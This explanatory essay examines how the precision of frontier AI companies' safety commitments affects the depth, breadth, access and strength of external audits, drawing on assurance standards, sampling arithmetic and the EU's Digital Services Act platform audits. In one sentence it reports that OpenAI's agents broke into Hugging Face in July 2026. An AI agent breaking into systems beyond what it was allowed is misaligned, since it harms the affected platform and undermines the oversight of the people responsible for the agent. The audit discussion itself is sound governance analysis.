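# How the Precision of AI Safety Commitments Affects the Scope of External Audits

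## Safety commitments, external audits and the meaning of scope

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and many of these companies publish promises about how they will keep the models from causing severe harm. Such a promise is a safety commitment, whether voluntary or required by law. In an external audit, someone independent of the company checks the commitment by examining the company's records, systems and conduct. Some commitments specify an action and when the company must take it, so an auditor can test them. Others promise only "appropriate" measures. The question is whether auditors examine more of a company when its commitments are testable than when they are vague.

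A precise safety commitment gives an external auditor something definite to check, and so more reason to ask for documents. But it also shows the company which documents it has to hand over and which it can keep to itself. The auditor could therefore see more detail about a narrower part of the company's work.

### What companies promise

Most of these commitments appear in safety frameworks, documents in which companies publish how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later, but only twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for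 dangerous capabilities. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In a typical framework, the company sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and lists the security measures and safeguards it will add when a model reaches one.

The wording of safety commitments varies a good deal. In the versions that METR collected, Amazon commits to applying "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI defines one of its biological thresholds by whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's wording is more precise because it specifies a type of user and a baseline, but two people could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

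The precision of a commitment is the degree to which two competent auditors with the same evidence would agree on whether the company kept it. A commitment can include numbers and still be imprecise. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize" to manage risk, and no auditor could find a breach of that wording, whatever the thresholds are. A commitment can also be precise without being demanding, such as a promise to hold one safety meeting a year.

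Legal duties also vary in precision. A detailed rule defines compliance in advance, while an open-ended duty leaves it to be judged later.

### Audits, reviews and evaluations

Suppose a company promises to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The test is a model evaluation, in which researchers put questions or scenarios to the model and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A compliance review is an outside check of whether the company did what it committed to do, which here means testing every model before release. An adequacy review is an outside check of whether the commitment and its implementation are enough to control the risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between compliance and adequacy.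 The distinction matters because a company that runs a weak test on every model before release could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

"Audit" is the least settled of these terms. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) recalled that when she started a governance lab at a civil society organisation, one of the first questions she was asked was "what's an audit?" Homewood and colleagues reserve the word for more formal exercises, usually against legal obligations, and use "reviews" when a company has imposed the standard on itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a more ambitious definition, in which an auditor with deep access to non-public information verifies a company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. This definition covers compliance and a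 fair part of adequacy, and the auditor's tools include model evaluations.

Compliance and adequacy reviews both need an audit criterion, which is what the auditor judges the company's actions against. In a compliance review, the criterion is the commitment itself, so its wording matters directly. If the wording is too broad, someone first has to operationalise it by turning it into checks that a reviewer can observe and score. An adequacy review takes its criterion from another source, such as an industry standard or an independent analysis of the risk. Vague wording should cause fewer problems there, although it is hard to judge whether a measure is sufficient when nobody has specified it.

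### Four dimensions of scope

People who say that an audit has a wide or narrow scope may mean any of four things.

Breadth is the range of risks, systems and activities an audit examines. An audit of one public chatbot for cyberattack risk is narrow. It would be broader if it also covered theft of the model and the company's internal use of it.

Depth is how far an audit goes beyond stated policy to records, observed practice and the auditor's own tests. For example, running a mock incident on the company's live systems is a deeper check than reading its incident-response policy. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers, which run roughly from shallowest to deepest: structural (organisation charts, board minutes), procedural (process documents, approval emails), operational (staff interviews, following a workflow from start to finish) and technical (system logs, tests of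 the models).

Access is the set of non-public documents, people, systems and models that an auditor may examine. More access makes an audit more intrusive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, is to spend four months working within OpenAI, but that OpenAI may withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds and will choose which staff the assessors can speak to.

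The last dimension is the strength of the conclusion. Auditors use the term "assurance" for the confidence a conclusion offers, with "reasonable" assurance being high and "limited" assurance lower. Brundage and colleagues give example conclusions of different strengths. At the weak end, an auditor reports that three weeks of outside testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. In a stronger example, an auditor reports having reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

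Access and depth are the easiest pair to confuse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days in all on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reported that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly below that of human researchers. The researchers had access to more material than they could examine in depth.

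Brundage and colleagues mostly treat the dimensions together. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a few weeks' work on a single system to continuous verification meant to catch deliberate deception, and duration, access, breadth and confidence all increase together along the scale. This makes sense for labelling audits but is less helpful for working out how a commitment's wording affects an audit's scope, because greater precision can increase some dimensions while reducing others.

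One company might promise to exercise appropriate care before deploying a model. Another might promise to run a named set of tests on every model before offering it to customers, and to have its head of security sign the results. The second company's auditor can ask for the list of releases, the dated test logs and the signatures, and a single missing signature is a breach. The audit has more depth, because a written policy is no longer enough evidence, and its conclusion is stronger. The auditor also gets more access, but only to those records. Breadth probably decreases, because the promise doesn't cover models that only the company's own engineers use, or dangers that the named tests were not built to find. Coverage, the share of the actual risk that falls within the audit criteria, can therefore be low even when the auditor's verdict is very firm.

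The first company's auditor could in principle examine all of it, since almost anything bears on "appropriate care", or could just read the policy. Both are consistent with the vague wording, so the audit's scope depends on something else.

### The company's duty and the auditor's procedure

A drafter can be precise about what the company must do and, separately, about what the auditor must do to check it. People who argue about precision often confuse the two.

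Homewood and colleagues focus on the company's obligations. They quote a clause in which Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on its models' capabilities and safeguards. They suggest replacing clauses like this with if-then commitments that name the conditions under which the company must consult experts. The reviewer would still be free to choose how to check whether the consultation took place.

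New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what auditors must measure. It requires automated hiring tools to undergo an independent audit that measures a specific bias metric. Bogen considers this excellent for comparing organisations but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. Her criticism is a good one, but it applies to the fixed measurement. It does not by itself show that a precise duty on employers would have the same defect if auditors could choose how to investigate it.

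The two kinds of precision can come in any combination. An open-ended duty to manage risk responsibly might be paired with a fixed ten-item checklist for the auditor. The resulting report would look exact, but readers would learn very little from it about how responsibly the company had behaved. Brundage and colleagues recommend something closer to the opposite pairing, a definite promise and an auditor with discretion. They want auditors to work within predefined criteria and a standard sequence of steps, but to choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. To verify the promise about named tests, such an auditor might rerun some of the tests, interview the people who ran them, and check that the company released the model it tested.

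The separation between method and substance is not complete. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors set the metrics and the criteria for success or failure. If a company has promised only that a model will be "safe enough", an auditor who sets those criteria is in effect deciding what the commitment requires, which gives the company a reason to want a say in the audit's method.

### The claim and its rivals

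Precise safety commitments may lead to deeper audits, and Homewood and colleagues explain why. When a commitment is subjective or open to interpretation, a reviewer may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine. Otherwise, the review becomes a box-ticking exercise, because the commitment covers such a wide range of behaviour that the company could hardly fail. They cite OpenAI's original 2023 framework, whose risk thresholds the company itself described as "speculative" and subject to continuing refinement. Precise commitments make compliance easier to check. If a company has promised a dated test and a signature, the auditor has a specific reason to ask for both, and the company will find it awkward to produce neither.

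One rival explanation is that access rights and auditor incentives matter far more than wording. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before release. It cut down its assessment and then got only four days. Under the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. More precise wording in a safety framework would not obviously have given SecureBio that time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Homewood and colleagues also note that auditors want to keep large clients, which can make them lenient.

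OpenAI's recent agreements with four outside assessors give this view some further support. The company ties all four to the same White House accord on AI safety, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Yet the assessors' terms differ in time and access, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reported. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the outlet is not a neutral observer, but the limits it lists come from the announcements themselves. The same promise has thus led to assessments of different scope, although the assessors are also studying different things, which would account for part of the variation.

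On the other rival view, wording matters, but precision narrows audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let organisations meet commitments in form but not in substance, and that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to assess instead of what is most relevant to risk. For example, an auditor might establish that the flagship product is well controlled but miss an internal tool with far broader permissions. People on both sides of this argument complain about box-ticking, either because any conduct can satisfy a vague commitment or because a precise one may cover very little.

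The narrowing and deepening claims could both be true of the same audit, since the first is mostly about breadth and coverage and the second is about depth and the strength of the conclusion. The access claim is a more serious challenge to both because it implies that the wording of a commitment makes no difference. Even so, wording and access might work together. A precise commitment could let an auditor with a legal right to evidence specify exactly which evidence to provide, but be of little use to an auditor who depends on the company's cooperation. The clearest way to separate these effects would be to vary only the wording while holding the company, the auditor and the access rights fixed.

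The question has become pressing because the accord's six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). On that timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before it finishes writing some of the standards to audit against. Three US states have also laid the foundation for audits of their own, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

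## How an auditor turns a commitment into a test

The White House accord's timetable allows an auditor to start work before the client has finished writing its standards, so the auditor has to ask whether there is anything to audit against yet. Accountants face the same problem whenever a client asks them to check something other than its accounts, such as its sustainability record or its compliance with a law. For this work they can follow a written standard, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition with amendments up to July 2022, keeps the same definitions.

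People who are not accountants may also follow the standard if their ethical and quality-control rules are at least as demanding as an accountancy firm's, so an AI evaluation organisation could adopt it. The standard is also a useful guide for organisations that don't adopt it, because it explains what makes a criterion usable and what an auditor can do with an unusable one.

### What makes a criterion suitable

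Before accepting the work, the auditor must judge whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. Relevant criteria produce results that help readers make decisions. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Reliable criteria let different auditors in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria produce results that readers can follow.

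Reliability is close to precision, since both depend on whether competent auditors would agree. Completeness is close to coverage, except that the IAASB measures completeness against the reader's decision, while coverage is a share of the actual risk. Suppose a company promises that two people will approve every request to access a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy of it. Most auditors would agree on whether the company kept this promise. The promise is also complete for a reader who only wants to know whether staff follow the approval rule, but it is badly incomplete for one who wants to know whether someone could steal the model, because a hacker could take the weights without requesting access.

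It is hard to write a criterion that is both reliable and complete. A broad phrase such as "strong security" covers every route to theft, but two auditors will disagree about what it requires. A list of named checks settles the disagreement but excludes from the audit every check the drafter forgot. A long enough list of precise checks could in principle be both reliable and complete, but nobody has agreed on one for frontier AI. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, the lack of technical standards for capability evaluations makes different assessors' results difficult to compare. The IAASB leaves auditors to judge the relative importance of the five characteristics.

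Precision also doesn't guarantee that a criterion measures the right thing. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction. One assessor might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another might count repeat purchases within three months. Both counts are precise, but a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

Unless there are signs to the contrary, auditors presume that a criterion is suitable if it comes from law or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process. They don't presume this of a company's own safety framework, so a loosely worded legal duty starts out with better standing than a carefully worded company promise.

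### The types of assurance engagement

In a reasonable-assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company has complied with a law "in all material respects". The auditor first has to understand the company's internal controls over the information under review, evaluate their design and establish that they are in place, which takes more than asking the responsible staff.

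Limited assurance takes less work. The auditor may examine fewer items and rely more on questioning staff and comparing figures than on testing controls. The auditor then concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the company failed to comply. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and readers have to check the auditor's summary of procedures to see how much was done.

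Engagements also differ in who measures the company's conduct against the criteria. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company, does this, and the auditor checks the result. For example, a company might announce "we complied with our safety framework this year" and hire a firm to check the announcement. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the conduct.

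### When the wording is too vague

Suppose the commitment reads "we protect model weights with strong security". The auditor can respond in several ways, and the choice greatly affects the audit's scope.

One response is to decline the engagement, which reduces the audit's scope to nothing. The IAASB requires auditors to decline if the criteria are unsuitable and the client won't change them, unless a law compels the auditor to go ahead. In that case, the report may not claim to follow the standard. If the auditor discovers the problem only after accepting the engagement, it can withdraw, or it can finish the work and issue a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer, which states that the auditor cannot reach a conclusion. The public gets no verdict from a disclaimer, even though the auditor may have had broad access and read many documents.

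Asking the company what it meant is more constructive. If the company answers with a list of security measures, the auditor has something to test, and the audit can have more depth and a stronger conclusion. But the company then determines the audit's breadth, and it has an incentive to list measures it already takes. IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021), written for auditors of sustainability reports, warns that criteria developed by the company may give management more opportunity for bias.

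The standard has some safeguards against this. Criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they would make the report misleading. The auditor should also consider who selected the criteria. The IAASB considers it desirable for the report's intended users, or whoever engaged the auditor, to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. This last safeguard is weak when the company engaged the auditor, because the company can then give the acknowledgment itself.

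The auditor can instead supply the definition, perhaps by reading "strong security" as conformity with a published security standard. This gives the auditor the most control over the audit's breadth, and the report can disclose any significant interpretation so readers know what the auditor tested. But the commitment itself is no more precise than before, so another auditor could choose a different definition next year, and a company that fails can object that it never promised to meet the auditor's definition.

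If only part of a commitment is testable, the auditor can report on that part alone. An audit of "strong security" might then cover staff access to the weights but not hacking. The report may need to explain that it doesn't cover the whole subject. When a client asks for a report on only part of a subject, the IAASB suggests that the auditor consider whether the client is leaving out more significant activities with worse results.

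Limited assurance doesn't solve the problem of a vague promise. Under the standard, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. The negative form of a limited assurance conclusion helps explain why, since an auditor who doesn't know what "strong security" excludes could truthfully report that nothing had come to light. Limited assurance would reduce the depth of the audit and the strength of the conclusion without making the criterion any clearer. An auditor also may not downgrade an engagement from reasonable to limited assurance because there isn't enough evidence.

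The auditor and the client can also agree on a list of procedures instead of a conclusion. The auditor might count the people with access to the weights, count how many of them have completed security training, and report both numbers. The IAASB doesn't classify this work as assurance. The agreed list determines the scope, and readers have to decide for themselves what the findings mean. In an assurance engagement, the auditor chooses the procedures and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up. An auditor working from an agreed list has much less reason to investigate further.

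Of these responses, only a new definition can keep the audit as broad as the original promise, and it is more likely to do so if someone other than the company writes it.

### Three ways to score a safety framework

Homewood and colleagues address the same problem in AI. They describe three methods a reviewer could use to assess compliance with a safety framework.

The method that takes the least work is to grade the text as written. The auditor marks each commitment either as pass or fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can follow the results easily because each grade corresponds to a sentence in the published framework. But where a sentence is vague, the grade depends heavily on how the auditor interprets it.

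Alternatively, the company can translate its commitments into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify risk. The company, or a professional services firm it hires, first lists objectives, the outcomes that must hold for each commitment to be kept. For each objective, it then identifies existing controls or designs new ones, and puts them in place before the review. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and records any deviations. Companies already use this method for financial reporting and cybersecurity. It gives them clearer instructions than a vague framework does, but it can be expensive, and rigid controls may slow a company's response to new risks. In ISAE 3000's terms, the client or its contractor is defining the criteria, so the concern about bias applies here too.

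The third method is to rate the maturity of the company's processes. Someone lists the processes that the commitments require, describes what each would look like at five levels, and sets a target, which is often level three, "defined and managed". Homewood and colleagues apply the method to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level one, the company does little or no forecasting. At level three, it has fully described its forecasting process, carries it out consistently and uses the results in management decisions. At level five, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the forecasts' scores. Reviewers rarely use maturity ratings to check compliance. Homewood and colleagues warn that the method may put too much weight on improving processes and too little on single fixes. For example,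 a company with excellent security processes could still have left one server exposed.

Because vague commitments invite box-ticking, Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment that needs further operationalisation after the review, so that the next version of the framework is easier to test. Turning a commitment into controls doesn't fully remove this risk. In their mock example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough to release, accurate after release. The five controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a check-in meeting after each release, and the reviewer marks each one yes or no. A company could get five yeses even if its safety case is wrong, because none of the controls requires anyone outside the company to check whether the argument still holds.

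More generally, translating a commitment into specific requirements changes what the auditor examines. "Strong security" is a promise about an outcome, namely that nobody steals the weights. When a company translates this promise into controls or maturity levels, it becomes a set of promises about processes. These are easier to audit, and keeping them should make theft less likely, but an auditor can confirm every one of them without testing whether a thief could succeed.

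### How far each tier of evidence reaches

Homewood and colleagues' four tiers of evidence differ in what they can establish. Structural evidence shows how a company intends to govern itself, but a reviewer who sees only this is unlikely to notice that practice has drifted from policy. Procedural evidence lets the reviewer check that a control exists and trace particular events, but staff who know that a reviewer will read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Operational evidence shows how people work day to day, including their unwritten habits. Technical evidence lets the reviewer compare the company's claims with data from its systems. It gives outsiders the most assurance, but it also creates the greatest risk of leaks and often requires specialist skills.

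The tiers roughly indicate an audit's depth, but they are a poor guide to how intrusive it is. Homewood and colleagues also rate each source for confidentiality. For example, querying a model through its public interface counts as technical evidence, yet anyone can do it. Board minutes are structural evidence, but they are more confidential than a document describing a process.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) apply the same four tiers to internal auditors. They separate audits of the model from audits of the technical and organisational systems around it, and they place weight protection and access controls in the second group. Testing how a model behaves therefore provides almost no evidence about whether its weights are safe from theft, and checking this requires access to the company's infrastructure. Gomez,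 Buick and colleagues also judge that findings about these systems stay useful for longer, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models do.

Homewood and colleagues suggest combinations of method and evidence. Their minimalist review grades the framework as written and uses only structural sources, while their comprehensive review uses a full set of controls and all four tiers. Pairing more precise criteria with deeper evidence is a sensible recommendation, but because the researchers chose the pairing, it is not evidence that one produces the other.

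### One promise in four wordings

Suppose a company could word its promise about model weights in any of four ways, while its auditor and the auditor's access rights stayed the same. Any difference between the resulting audits would then come from the wording.

| Wording | Evidence the auditor requests | Tier | Possible conclusion | What stays unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We protect model weights with strong security" | Nothing definite: perhaps the security policy, perhaps everything | Any | None until someone defines "strong" | Impossible to tell in advance |
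| "We publish a security policy each year" | The published policy and its date | Structural | The company published the policy this year | Whether the policy is any good and whether staff follow it |
| "Two named people approve each access, reviewed every 90 days" | List of approvers, access requests, approvals, review records, access logs | Procedural, plus technical if the auditor uses the logs | The company followed its approval rule, in all material respects, during the period | Whether approvers think before they sign; theft by any route that bypasses approval |
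| "An outside team with a stated budget and 30 days fails to copy the weights" | Rules of the exercise, the team's records, system logs, or a new attack by the auditor | Technical | A team with this budget failed to copy the weights in 30 days | Richer or more patient attackers, insiders if the rules exclude them, later changes to the systems |

Greater precision doesn't always lead to a deeper audit. The annual-policy promise is as precise as any of the others, and every competent auditor would reach the same verdict on it with reasonable assurance, probably within an hour. But it gives the auditor no grounds to ask for anything beyond a public document, so the auditor learns nothing about whether the weights are secure. A determined auditor with good access could learn far more from the vague promise of "strong security", by supplying a demanding definition and testing against it.

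The two-approver promise is a better case for precision, because it turns a general worry about insiders into a fault that an auditor can find. But what the auditor finds depends on where the search begins. An auditor who checks the approval forms for two signatures can find a form with only one, but not an engineer who opened the weights without filling in a form. To find that engineer, the auditor has to start from the system's access log and look for the approval that should match each entry. Both searches test the same promise, but the second requires technical evidence.

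The auditor could test the break-in promise either by checking an exercise that somebody else has run or by attacking the systems independently. The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar distinction for tests of AI models, between confirming the developer's own assessment and applying the assessor's own methods. Confirming the exercise might mean little more than reading the outside team's report, which would be a fairly shallow audit of a very demanding promise. A more careful auditor would ask whether the exercise measured real ability to steal weights. The Forum raises the same kind of doubt about "capture the flag" hacking contests, which may test puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill.

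The break-in promise also shows that a commitment can be precise without being reliable in the IAASB's sense. Two auditors who read the same records would agree on whether the team copied the weights. But if each auditor hired a new team with the same budget, one team might succeed and the other fail.

### How many records to check

A large company may grant access to its weights thousands of times a year, so an auditor of the two-approver promise will usually examine a sample of those grants. The auditor can read all of the 90-day reviews, because there are only about four a year.

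Suppose that 5% of the approvals are faulty, for instance because only one person signed. If the auditor draws one record at random, the chance that it is sound is 0.95. If the auditor draws 25 records independently, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times, or 0.95^25, which is about 0.28. The probability of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 0.72, or about 72%.

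If one approval in twenty has a fault, an honest auditor who checks 25 records has more than a one-in-four chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the auditor needs to check 59 records, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is no more than 0.05.

The required sample grows quickly as faults become rarer. If 1% of approvals are faulty, 25 records have only a 22% chance of including one, and the auditor needs 299 to reach 95%. Dividing three by the fault rate approximates the sample needed for 95%, giving 60 records at a 5% fault rate and 300 at 1%. The total number of records matters less than people tend to expect. If there were only 200 approvals, ten of them faulty, an auditor who sampled 25 different records would find at least one fault about 75% of the time, compared with 72% if the total were very large.

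An auditor giving limited assurance may select fewer items than one giving reasonable assurance, even when the commitment's wording is identical. Going from 59 records to 25 raises the chance of missing a 5% fault rate from about 5% to 28%. Precise wording makes the sample possible, but its size depends heavily on the type of engagement.

Readers could easily overestimate what a clean sample shows. If 59 records contain no faults, the auditor has good grounds to believe that the fault rate is below 5%, but with 1,000 approvals a year, dozens could still be faulty. That would be acceptable for many business processes, and an opinion that a company complied "in all material respects" allows for some exceptions. But the company's promise covers "each access", and a thief only has to copy the weights once. The auditor therefore has to decide whether a single unauthorised access is material, and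 the wording about two approvers and 90 days doesn't settle that. Under the IAASB's standards, materiality is a matter of professional judgement, based on what could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's readers.

Sampling also works only if the auditor can recognise a fault from the record. A missing signature is obvious, but two signatures from people who approve every request without reading it look the same as careful approval, however many records the auditor checks. To tell the difference, the auditor would have to interview the approvers or watch them work.

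The same reasoning applies to the break-in promise, where one exercise is a sample of one. If teams of this kind succeed half the time, a single exercise has a 50% chance of giving the company a clean result. It would take five independent teams to have at least a 95% chance that one or more succeeds (1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97). Few companies would want to pay five teams or let them all try to steal their most valuable asset.

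### Documents, processes and outcomes

The depth of an audit depends heavily on what the company has committed to. If it commits to producing a document, the auditor only needs to read the document. If it commits to a process, the auditor needs records of the process and perhaps a chance to observe it. If it commits to an outcome, the auditor must test whether the outcome holds, which usually requires access to the systems themselves. Precision makes the auditor's requests more specific and the verdict firmer, but it doesn't change the type of commitment. If a company replaces a commitment to "strong security" with one to publish a document every year, the commitment is more precise, but the audit is shallower because the company has now promised a document instead of an outcome.

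A commitment to an outcome is better than the other two in some ways and worse in others. An auditor can't tell from a failed break-in whether the company's defences were good or the attackers were unlucky, and the result is weak evidence about next month, when the systems may have changed. Approval records are weaker evidence of security, but they cover the whole year and can show where a weakness lies. The standard allows an auditor to give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, at different levels of assurance. One report on model weights could therefore give reasonable assurance that staff followed the approval rule and only limited assurance about resistance to attack.

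## What auditors did with precise and vague duties in the EU's platform audits

The comparison of wordings about model weights had to be hypothetical because no frontier AI company has had one auditor test four versions of the same promise. The nearest real equivalent is the audits of large social media services, online shops and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA imposes a long list of duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some duties are precise and others are very open-ended, and the same auditor has to judge all of them in the same year.

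### Why the audits allow a comparison

According to the Council of the EU's summary of the rule, an independent auditor must assess each of these platforms every year against all its duties under the DSA and any codes of conduct it has signed up to. The platform hires and pays the auditor and must give it access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must aim for reasonable assurance on every duty. The company, the year, the access rights and the required level of assurance are therefore the same for every duty in an audit, so they can't explain why an auditor might examine one duty closely and another superficially.

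Several of the duties are fairly precise. Article 34(3) requires platforms to keep the documents supporting their risk assessments for at least three years. Article 24(5) requires them to submit to a public database their reasons for each decision to remove or restrict content. Article 42(2) requires them to publish information about their content moderators, including accuracy rates in each official EU language.

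The duties on systemic risk are much more open-ended. Articles 34(1) and 34(2) require platforms to identify and assess the risks their services pose to elections, public health and fundamental rights, among other things, and Article 35(1) requires them to mitigate those risks. Two auditors would be much more likely to disagree about whether a video app has done enough to protect an election than about whether a file exists.

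### What the first 19 audits found

The platforms published the first 19 audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, or explains why it can't reach one. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

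*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) tabulates the audit results. Wikipedia was the only platform that complied with every item that applied to it, 77 in total. Booking.com complied with 33 out of 80. Its auditor found it non-compliant on 17 and could not reach a conclusion on the other 30.

Most platforms did much better than Booking.com. Zornetta's table adds up to 1,305 applicable items across the 19 platforms. Auditors found full compliance on about 81% of these and non-compliance on 39, or 3%. Booking.com and X account for 26 of the 39. The choice of auditor may also have mattered a good deal. Auditors called 57 items inconclusive for lack of evidence, 55 of them in Deloitte's four audits, which covered Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando. EY and KPMG had none. Deloitte's clients may have kept worse records, but it would be surprising if no EY or KPMG client had the same problem.

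The errors that auditors found in the platforms' transparency reports are the best evidence here that precise duties lead to deeper checks. An auditor can recalculate the numbers in these reports, and notice missing or wrongly organised data, without a theory of online harm. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different figures from the published ones. Booking.com's auditor found mistakes in the company's count of the government orders it had received about unsafe or illegal products. X left out the error rates of its automated moderation. Amazon organised its moderator data by store, although the law requires it by language.

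Auditors checked other precise duties only superficially because those duties required nothing deeper. Article 42(1) requires platforms to publish a transparency report every six months, and all 19 passed. Article 42(2), which covers the report's contents, applied to 17 platforms, and only nine passed outright. An auditor can visit a website to confirm that a report exists, but needs internal data to check the accuracy rates in it.

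An auditor can also check too little. FTI Consulting, which audited X, found that X complied with the duty to send its moderation decisions to the public database. Yet X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions against content that broke its terms of service, while the database contained no entries in which X reported using automated means. Both sources are public, so anyone could have found the mismatch by comparing them. Zornetta suspects that FTI checked whether X was submitting its decisions but not whether the submissions were complete.

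### Keeping documents and judging risks

Articles 34(1) and 34(3) are useful to compare because they concern the same risk assessments. The auditor has to establish under Article 34(3) that the platform kept the supporting documents, and under Article 34(1) that the assessment was diligent.

Albert reviewed all 19 reports and found positive conclusions on document-keeping in every one except X's, where FTI could not verify that the company had produced or kept the necessary documents. Conclusions on the open-ended risk duties were also mostly positive. Only X received any negative conclusions on these duties, and auditors declined to give an opinion on four other platforms that the European Commission was investigating.

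Auditors passed most platforms on both the precise and the open-ended duties, but a pass on the risk duties showed much less than it seemed to. Albert found that auditors had largely limited themselves to procedural checks of whether the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a mitigation measure, and had paperwork that broadly matched the DSA's formal requirements. A platform could pass all of these checks with a risk assessment that badly underestimated the harm.

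The duty to assess new features shows how auditors avoided judging substance. A platform must carry out a new risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. In at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditor recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. But none of these auditors said the platform should have assessed a particular feature before launching it. To say so, they would have had to decide what counts as a critical impact, which neither the law nor the Commission had settled.

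### The tests that auditors listed

Auditors must describe their procedures in the published reports, so readers can compare what they did for different duties. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel quotes tests from EY's reports on Facebook and YouTube and from FTI's report on X. The table combines some of these with tests that Zornetta and Albert describe.

| Duty | Platform and auditor | What the auditor reported | What the test left open | Described by |
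|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send moderation decisions to the database "without undue delay" | YouTube, EY | 14% of submissions missed YouTube's own four-day benchmark | Whether four days is soon enough | Zornetta |
| Confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content | Facebook, EY | Inspected a submission and saw that a confirmation followed automatically | Other devices, users and types of report | Holznagel |
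| Write terms of service in clear, plain language | X, FTI | Ran specific readability tests and disclosed the benchmark | Whether users understand the terms | Holznagel |
| Assess systemic risks | YouTube, EY | Inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds and rationale for each risk | Whether the scores are right and whether YouTube missed a risk | Holznagel |
| Assess how the platform's own systems influence those risks | X, FTI | Found basic gaps, including a data-risk assessment that X said existed but did not produce | How serious the unassessed risks are | Albert |

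EY compared what the platform did with what it had to do when auditing the database and the confirmation message, but for the risk assessment it examined YouTube's reasoning about its own conduct. Holznagel finds it unclear whether EY ever questioned the scoring criteria or formed its own view of the risks, though he thinks the wording of the audit report suggests it did not.

"Clear" and "plain" are vague words, but FTI measured them with a readability test and named the benchmark it used. Readability scores are crude, and a misleading sentence can still score well. Even so, FTI showed that an auditor can make a vague duty measurable without waiting for the company or the regulator to define it.

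Narrow duties did not guarantee thorough tests either. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight social media platforms checked Article 26(2), which requires a platform to give users a way to declare that a post is commercial. All eight platforms passed. The only procedure every auditor used was questioning managers or the staff responsible for the control. For five of the seven platforms with a dedicated disclosure tool, auditors checked whether the label was visible on the interface, and for two they checked whether it had been translated into EU languages. Only Deloitte stated its sample size, which was one video.

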